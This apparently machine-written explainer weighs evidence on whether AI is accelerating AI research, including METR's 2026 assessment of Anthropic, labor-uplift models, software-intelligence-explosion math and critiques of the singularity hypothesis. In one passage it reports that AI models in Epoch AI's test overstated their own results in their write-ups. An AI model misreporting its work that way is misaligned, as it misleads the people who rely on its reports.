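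Growth in computing power is the clearest case. Suppose, for simplicity, that horizons grow in proportion to the computing power used for training, and that both have been growing 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If growth in computing power then fell to 1.5-fold a year, horizons would double every 20 months, and a one-month horizon would arrive six and a half years after Opus 4.6 instead of a little over two. A curve fitted to the earlier points would give no sign of the slowdown. But data centers take years to plan and build, so a forecaster who knew the cause could see it coming. A full order book for chips would be a reason to trust the extrapolation for another year or two.

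Real trends have several causes, which researchers can try to separate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Better data helped as much as multiplying computing power by 12, and better recipes as much as multiplying it by 3.7. If this also holds for the largest models, forecasters should worry more about a shortage of better data than a shortage of better recipes. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the tests were fairly easy.

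Knowing what caused a spurt can also show that it won't be repeated. When Claude Mythos appeared to make six months of progress in two, Todd noted that it cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times as large. A company that increases its training budget that much gets some of its future progress early, but it can't keep multiplying the budget by five every few months. If gw is right about OpenAI's pretraining, the steep part of the loss curve won't be repeated either, because OpenAI was catching up on two lost years, which it can do only once.

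## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The reason Anthropic's models have been improving so quickly matters a great deal to forecasters, because AI that helps build better AI could keep speeding up progress, unlike a one-off catch-up. METR investigated the reason in its assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models and the date each became available to most employees. Release dates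 alone would be misleading, because a model can help with research for months before the public hears of it. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

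### How much faster the models improved

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
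| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two years at the old pace. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mainly from different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across benchmark tasks, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The data therefore don't rule out a speed-up of only 10%.

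METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model had given a speed-up of about 1.7. Adding newer internal models raised this to 1.9, which would be unlikely if progress had returned to its old pace after one jump. But Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. If its normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR measured, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

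Most of the team agreed on a doubling, based on benchmarks and other evidence. Their conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, which makes recent growth harder to measure.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But when the speed-up began in late 2025, METR thought, factors other than AI had probably played a large part.

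Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speedup was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was mostly helping people do research, since METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

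Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the benefit of reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. If so, Anthropic's progress could have stayed at double speed without help from AI in the research. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Nostalgebraist's explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 but conflicts with the 80% figure.

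### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

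Readers can therefore examine the AECI estimate but not METR's reasons for the 80%. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Publishing the redacted evidence might therefore not settle the matter.

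In one case, outsiders can compare a public statement with the private version. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

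A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's view that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the review or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the factor-of-two threshold.

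### From doubled progress to a tenfold labor uplift

Cotra reached the rough estimate of a tenfold labor uplift in three steps, each with its own assumption.

1. **Training compute grows at its old rate.** A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute doesn't speed up, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. (These figures match a normal split in which algorithms supply between two-thirds and half of progress.) Cotra widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
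2. **Labor and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute stays on trend.** Cotra used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for combining inputs, in which the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labor × experiment compute). To raise the pace 2 to 3 times with labor alone, labor must increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months, keeping up the doubled pace takes even more labor than starting it did, so the uplift today may be about 10.

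Cotra called the result very uncertain. A tenfold uplift here means that every researcher thinks, reads, talks and does everything else ten times as fast. That is much more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The second step is especially sensitive to its assumption. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI safety at Redwood Research, uses a similar formula with slightly different weights:

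pace of algorithmic progress = labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Greenblatt assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, so doubling the total requires algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast and a labor uplift of about 5.3. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also treats values of 0.3 and 0.7 for the exponent on labor as somewhat plausible. The required uplift is 21 with an exponent of 0.3 and 3.7 with 0.7. Anthropic once estimated that doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times the fourfold uplift its staff reported. Greenblatt considers that estimate far too high.

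The range of METR's estimate matters as much. The table applies Greenblatt's central figures to METR's three possible speeds and credits AI with 80% of the extra speed. (For the middle row, Lifland and colleagues used a slightly lower AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7.)

| Overall pace | Pace with AI's contribution only | Pace of algorithmic progress needed | Labor uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
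| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 9.3 |

These figures leave out Cotra's third step, which would raise all of them. Even so, an uplift below 2 would be enough at the bottom of METR's range, and many people outside Anthropic would find an uplift of that size unremarkable.

### The case for experiment compute

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later doubted the assumption that experiment compute stayed on trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

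Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic would have been foolish not to increase its experiment compute. If AI lets researchers write up ten ideas in the time they used to spend on one, each extra chip for testing ideas becomes more valuable. Increasing experiment compute changes Cotra's calculation a lot. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress takes a labor uplift of 5.3 if experiment compute stays on trend, but only 3 if it is twice its trend. If labor and compute rise by the same factor, a factor of 2.5 is enough.

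Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the extra compute is accounted for. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that when both inputs grow by the same factor, the exponents divide the credit 55 to 45, so METR's 80% becomes 44% for AI and 36% for compute.

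This calculation assumes that every additional chip costs Anthropic the same. But the company has to buy more chips or take them from training and paying customers, and the more it takes, the greater the loss from each additional chip. Barlark reports that AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Tadepalli thinks such a steep rise is unlikely. However, the argument is about what a sensible company would do, and nobody outside Anthropic has published figures for what Anthropic did.

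The two sides may also be counting AI's contribution differently. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, someone could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. The difference matters for a forecast because Anthropic can give its researchers a better model without giving them more chips, but it can't keep moving chips from customers to experiments for long. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks.

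### What a sevenfold uplift would mean

In an earlier explainer, Tadepalli used a labor uplift of 7, meaning that AI makes every researcher seven times as fast, to explain most of the acceleration. Tadepalli later found the implications of that number unbelievable. If it were right, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its best models.

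The first figure comes from Greenblatt's formula, in which cutting labor to a seventh slows algorithmic progress to about 34% of its former pace, the same as cutting experiment compute to 9%. The second figure fits the assumption that research output grows with the square root of headcount, so a fiftieth of the staff does about a seventh of the work.

OpenAI asked its researchers about trade-offs like these. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, the compute answer implies an uplift of 1.34 and the headcount answer 1.29, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is larger, but not by much.

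The agreement between the two answers is encouraging, since a respondent could hardly have made them match on purpose. But the result depends on the exponents, and Greenblatt's other plausible values give anything from 1.2 to 2.3 for the compute answer. The comparison was with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025 that was already useful, so the uplift over having no AI must be higher. GPT-5.2 is still close to the right baseline for explaining a speed-up that began in late 2025.

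OpenAI's answers can't show what happened at Anthropic, which may use AI more or have better internal models. Researchers may also find it hard to judge how much it would hurt a team to lose a third of its chips. But the question is more informative than asking people how much faster they feel, because it makes them compare AI with something whose value they know.

### Why self-reported speedups are weak evidence

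Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures when asked directly. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji reactions to report how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work. The average in October was about 12 times. Cotra noted that this matched the calculated uplift of 10 surprisingly well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR had good reason to be careful. In early 2025, it ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI only on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. Kwa (2026) recalls that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. They had little experience with AI tools, which explains part of the error and doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff today. The trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them.

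The tools have improved a lot since then, and their effect has become harder to measure. METR had trouble recruiting developers who expected AI to help them for its later study, which found speedups of only 1.04x to 1.2x. According to Kwa, developers' preference for using AI eventually made a randomized trial impossible. In a METR survey, engineers and researchers reported an average uplift of around 2x. So AI has very probably gone from slowing some developers down to speeding most of them up, but the best method for measuring the speedup no longer works in its original form.

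Surveys inside AI companies have further problems. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticized the company's employee survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It was objecting to the survey's use as reassurance, but the same weaknesses apply when people use a survey to show that progress is fast.

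The word "uplift" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research distinguishes between speeding up everything a person does and speeding up the tasks that person does now. Suppose AI makes 80% of someone's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged. If asked about their uplift, the person might well answer "12 times", but they would finish the whole job only 3.75 times as fast. People also start doing things they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI. If AI builds a chart in an hour that would have taken a person a week, the speedup is real, but the chart may not have been worth a week of work.

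Tadepalli suspects that asking people to state their productivity gain as a multiple inflates their answers. Someone who readily reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive". Tadepalli used AI to write a review of METR's assessment in eight hours. Without AI, the review would have taken a full working week, so the speedup was fivefold, but Tadepalli wouldn't claim the same speedup for a typical week.

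Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by using the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers produce. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps only with coding, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work than the formula assumes. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding and more on other work. To produce eight times as much code in less time, AI must have made coding much more than eight times as fast.

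The amount of useful code is less certain. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they used AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code equally wordy, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with high-stakes code, the uplift falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, which in Greenblatt's model makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions, and the estimate is from July, before Anthropic's latest models. The 2.5 estimate still suggests an effect well above OpenAI's 1.3 and well below the Slack polls' 12.

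### DeepMind's report and Epoch AI's test

If AI is responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration, other companies with similar models should also be speeding up. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

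A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have been talking about newer models. Or AI may have been compensating for new ideas getting harder to find, in which case progress could depend on AI but stay steady. The October report deserves more weight because it contains measurements, whereas "major factor" could mean almost any amount.

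Tadepalli also argues that if better internal AI were decisive, the companies that had it should have pulled further ahead. Instead, DeepMind's new Gemini models have caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks, though DeepMind's models seemed much weaker six months ago. This is some evidence against a very large uplift from AI, but Google may have caught up by spending more on chips, in which case AI could still be helping Anthropic a lot.

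Epoch AI's October test shows what AI can do without researchers. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the gain from a training method developed by humans, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved only 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

These results conflict with METR's less than they seem to, because an AI that could not have come up with a good idea may still help a person get it working many times faster. The help described in METR's interviews is mostly of this kind. But these results count against extrapolating from the present speed-up to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because a SAR would also have to supply the ideas. They also suggest that the speed-up might stop growing once AI writes all the code, because researchers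 would then be limited by how fast they can think of things worth testing.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation of Anthropic's acceleration makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| AI makes researchers much faster | More algorithmic progress per unit of experiment compute, with further gains after each better model |
| Anthropic expanded its experiment compute | Experiment compute well above its earlier trend, with little or no rise in progress per unit |
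| Reasoning training arrived late | One change of pace in late 2025, then steady growth |
| The earlier period was unusually slow | A smaller speed-up when the comparison covers more years |

Anthropic already has the data for the first two rows. It could publish experiment compute as an index that starts at 100 in 2024, which would show how fast compute grew without revealing how many chips the company has. Algorithmic progress is more commercially sensitive, but an outside evaluator could report whether progress per unit of compute had risen by more than a stated amount. Testing the third row only requires waiting for more models. If AECI keeps climbing at 1.9 times the old rate through several clearly better models, AI is probably contributing less than METR thinks, unless ideas are getting harder to find at just the rate that offsets AI's contribution.

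Anthropic could also ask its own researchers OpenAI's trade-off question, both about losing AI altogether and about going back to last year's models. An answer near 90% of their compute would support Cotra's figure, and one near 30% would support Tadepalli's.

An experiment would give better evidence than any survey. Few researchers would agree to work without AI, but a company could randomly choose which teams get a new internal model a month early, hold the teams' experiment compute fixed, and have people who don't know which teams got it early judge the results. That would measure the gain from one model to the next, which is what forecasters extrapolate. Epoch AI could extend its own test by giving the same problem and computing budget to people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone.

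Outside the AI companies, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that AI has increased the rate of discovery. Discoveries are a more direct measure of research progress than lines of code, but public records omit the algorithms that AI companies keep secret.

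## Whether automated AI research would lead to superintelligence

Even if a company builds a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and hands its research over to thousands of copies, superintelligence might not follow. The copies would have to keep speeding up progress while the easy improvements ran out and the supply of chips stayed limited. AI that excelled at AI research would also have to become excellent at law, medicine, management and almost everything else people do with their minds.

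### The feedback loop

Arguments about whether progress would keep accelerating often start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI software:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much useful work a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and E is research effort. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves, and θ is a constant.

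What happens after automation depends mainly on the ratio r = λ/β. If λ is 1, r is the number of times software doubles each time total research effort to date doubles.

With human researchers, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. If labor grows in proportion to software, a doubling of software doubles the workforce. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one did. Dividing this by the doubled workforce shows how the time per doubling changes:

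r = 1.5: 2^(1/1.5) / 2 = 1.59 / 2 ≈ 0.79
r = 0.7: 2^(1/0.7) / 2 = 2.69 / 2 ≈ 1.35

Each doubling therefore takes 0.79 times as long as the last in one case and 1.35 times as long in the other. The table shows the effect over ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, if the first takes four months (an invented figure).

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
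| Fifth doubling | 1.6 months | 4 months | 13 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2 weeks | 4 months | Nearly 5 years |
| All ten | 17 months | 40 months | Nearly 18 years |

Cotra calls the accelerating case "foom" and the slowing one "fizzle". When r is 1.5, the formula predicts infinite efficiency after about 19 months, much like the superexponential curve that titotal criticized, so it must fail at some point. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by the research group Forethought, therefore includes a limit on how good software can get. It puts the possible efficiency gains at 6 to 16 factors of ten, or roughly 20 to 53 doublings.

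Forethought's model also includes the size of the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research. A large jump can matter a lot even if r is below 1. Suppose automation at first makes software progress ten times as fast, and r is 0.7. Progress would slow to its old pace after about eight doublings, but those eight would take less time than three did before automation. Software would then be about 250 times as efficient as when the jump began. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence.

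### Where the estimates of r come from

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers estimate how much playing strength each change adds. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 13% chance that the true value is above 1.

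Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Its median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but values below 1 also fit the data. For each field, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement, and it measured effort by the number of people publishing relevant papers. The computer vision data track how much computing power it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement learning data track how much experience a system needs. Neither measures exactly how many AI researchers a company could run on its chips.

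Economists have estimated r at about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, and Epoch AI calculated 0.25. Software research therefore seems to have unusually high returns, but Epoch AI didn't consider this strong evidence that software alone could drive runaway progress. It thought acceleration was much more likely if companies also kept adding computing power.

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought are more optimistic, arguing that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate. But the forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that their work draws heavily on Epoch AI's estimates, so the two groups mostly differ in how they interpret the same limited data.

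All of these estimates describe human researchers. In a discussion of *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a forum post from January 2026, one participant agreed that returns to human research may be weak evidence about a late stage in which AI works very differently from people. But the participant argued that early automated researchers may resemble a large human workforce, and that if returns were too low at that stage, the acceleration might never start. The participant also expected partial automation to provide better evidence soon.

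### Whether chips would hold progress back

An automated researcher might think of an idea in seconds but need many chips for days to test it. The calculation above leaves out this testing time and hardware. Epoch AI warns that such a model overstates the case for runaway progress if software advances depend on experiments and better software doesn't greatly reduce the computing power those experiments need.

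In the Cobb-Douglas formulas that people have used to analyze Anthropic's acceleration, research input is labor^s × compute^(1−s). If computing power stays fixed, doubling the workforce multiplies research input by only 2^s, so progress accelerates only if r × s is greater than 1. Cotra gave labor and experiment compute equal weight, which would require an r above 2. Greenblatt's central value for s, 0.55, would require an r above 1.8. The chess estimate of r is less than half of either threshold.

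*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a forum post, gives computing power two-thirds of the weight in research input and labor one-third. Its growth rates, based on an AI lab, are 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for labor and 1.1 for software. Research input therefore grew at ⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85, or 1.15, and dividing software growth by this rate gives an r of about 0.96. If computing power stops growing, only labor's third still contributes, and the effective value of r drops to about 0.32. The post acknowledges that the data are weak. Average growth rates would miss a sudden advance like the first reasoning models, and extending the equation to millions of automated researchers takes it far beyond anything observed.

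One reply is that better software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If it can train the same model with half the computation, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that size. But it will probably also want to experiment on larger models, since some ideas work only on small models.

Another reply is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this. An AI model designed a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, and a separate coding agent carried them out, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the result. The computing budget was 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The score was the compute that the best human expert had needed to reach a given result, divided by the compute the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. In Greenblatt's formula, making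 experiment compute go 2.3 times as far makes algorithmic progress about 1.45 times as fast.

This partly addresses the compute bottleneck. If the multiplier kept growing along with the software, it would have the same effect as a growing supply of chips, and the required r would fall back toward 1. Sherburn found that the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. However, the quality of the models' final results did not improve any faster. The benchmark also has only eight tasks, and its budget of 40 chip-hours is tiny compared with what it takes to test an idea on a very large model. Careful design may save less compute in those larger experiments, because some questions about large models can probably be answered only by training one.

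Forecasters in 2025 doubted that automation would soon have a dramatic effect. In the METR pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI had surpassed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. When they instead assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought this threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. The sample was small, and METR's later estimate that Anthropic had already doubled its pace might have changed many of the answers.

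### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that the claim is so unusual that it needs very strong evidence, and he also gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

- **Ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because spending on research rose enough to make up for an 18-fold fall in its productivity.
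- **One slow step can hold up the rest.** This is the limit Narayanan described for software engineers, applied to AI's improvement of itself.
- **Physical resources run out.** New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** Exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

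The feedback model already includes the first reason, since β represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Thorstad acknowledges that some supporters of the hypothesis include diminishing returns in their models. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does, so examples from drug research can't settle the question without an estimate of r for AI. The point about slow steps is stronger, and experiments are the obvious candidate for such a step.

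The argument from chess ratings depends on the choice of scale. A 400-point lead in the Elo system corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so if a player's rating rises linearly, their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad invited supporters to produce a plausible measure of ability that had grown exponentially. METR published one the following year, the time horizon. But a task that takes a person twice as long doesn't necessarily require twice as much intelligence, so the time horizon doesn't fully answer the objection.

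Thorstad also criticizes the evidence for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers compared the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a small difference in ability led to a huge difference in what they could design. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

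Much of the recent evidence is also limited to AI at today's level. A year of faster progress at Anthropic shows how research responds to current AI, but not how it would respond after twenty more doublings. Thorstad gives world population as an example of a trend that stopped. It grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted it would be infinite by 2026.

However, Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may do little to stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The AI Futures Project counts an AI as superintelligent if its lead over the best humans is only twice their lead over the median professional. The project's forecasts could therefore come true even if Thorstad is right that AI will never undergo a long intelligence explosion.

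### From AI research to every other field

The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from a SAR to AI that matches top experts in nearly everything (TED-AI) as one more milestone in AI research. People who expect a long wait usually reject this assumption, and Tadepalli argues that METR's findings about Anthropic give them no reason to accept it. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear answers will hold AI back, but hasn't settled on a view.

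AI research is in some ways an easy field for AI to learn, because a program runs or crashes, and researchers can often see within hours whether a change to a model raised or lowered its score. In many other fields, results take much longer. A company may not know for five years whether a strategy worked, and running a thousand copies of an AI strategist would not shorten the wait. Other work has no agreed right answer. Two experienced judges can read the same contract differently, and training an AI to please one of them might teach it to write persuasively without teaching it to judge well.

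One good reply is that human experts also get slow feedback, and TED-AI only has to match them. Another is that doctors become experts after seeing a limited number of patients, which supports Kokotajlo's view that automated researchers could design AI that needs much less data. Hospitals, courts and companies also have decades of records showing how past decisions turned out, although much of what experts know is never written down.

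AI has recently become better at learning in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must explore environments it hasn't seen before and work out how to solve them. On 96% of the levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. This weakens the claim that AI can learn only from enormous amounts of data. But the environments respond immediately to every action, so the test doesn't show whether AI could learn as efficiently from results that arrive years later.

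### What AI could and couldn't judge in 2026

AI advanced very quickly in 2026 in fields with checkable answers. By the time Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* that it achieved the same score on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A leading specialist could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while physicists from neighboring fields would take considerably longer. Astra's average cost was less than $3 per problem. One system reached specialist level in both fields, which supports the idea that ability spreads from one field to another, at least where the answers are checkable.

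AI agents have also done well at AI safety research when the goal was a measurable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that would reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery, in other models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the humans' ideas didn't improve their results.

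AI did much worse at judging which safety research was worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Human researchers would score an estimated 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

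This is evidence of a weakness, but the test is small, and each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and 77% of the time after Baig and colleagues kept only confident answers with large differences in score. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with the experts and can't show whether the experts were right. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the models also had too little opportunity to think.

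Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs were among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, far fewer than guessing would, so it may have been making a consistent mistake. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answers the question. Better training might correct this tendency.

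Other tests suggest that AI is weakest at choosing what to work on. On Sherburn's benchmark, the best model designed experiments better than human experts, but the experimenters had supplied the research problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found the same pattern in political science, a field with few checkable answers. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

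*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI the research literature up to 2025 and compared its proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The AI got the broad directions right but was far behind on concrete approaches. The comparison could underrate an AI with better ideas than the researchers had, since it rewards similarity to what people did. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that excellent execution will bring good judgment with it.

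These weaknesses could delay a SAR as well as TED-AI, because a SAR also has to choose research directions. Building one would show that AI can learn at least one kind of judgment that is hard to test. But AI companies could train that judgment by checking which directions eventually produced better models. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that in safety research, people still have to decide which measurements are worth improving. Lawyers, managers and policymakers face the same difficulty, and a SAR's success in its own field wouldn't show how to overcome it.

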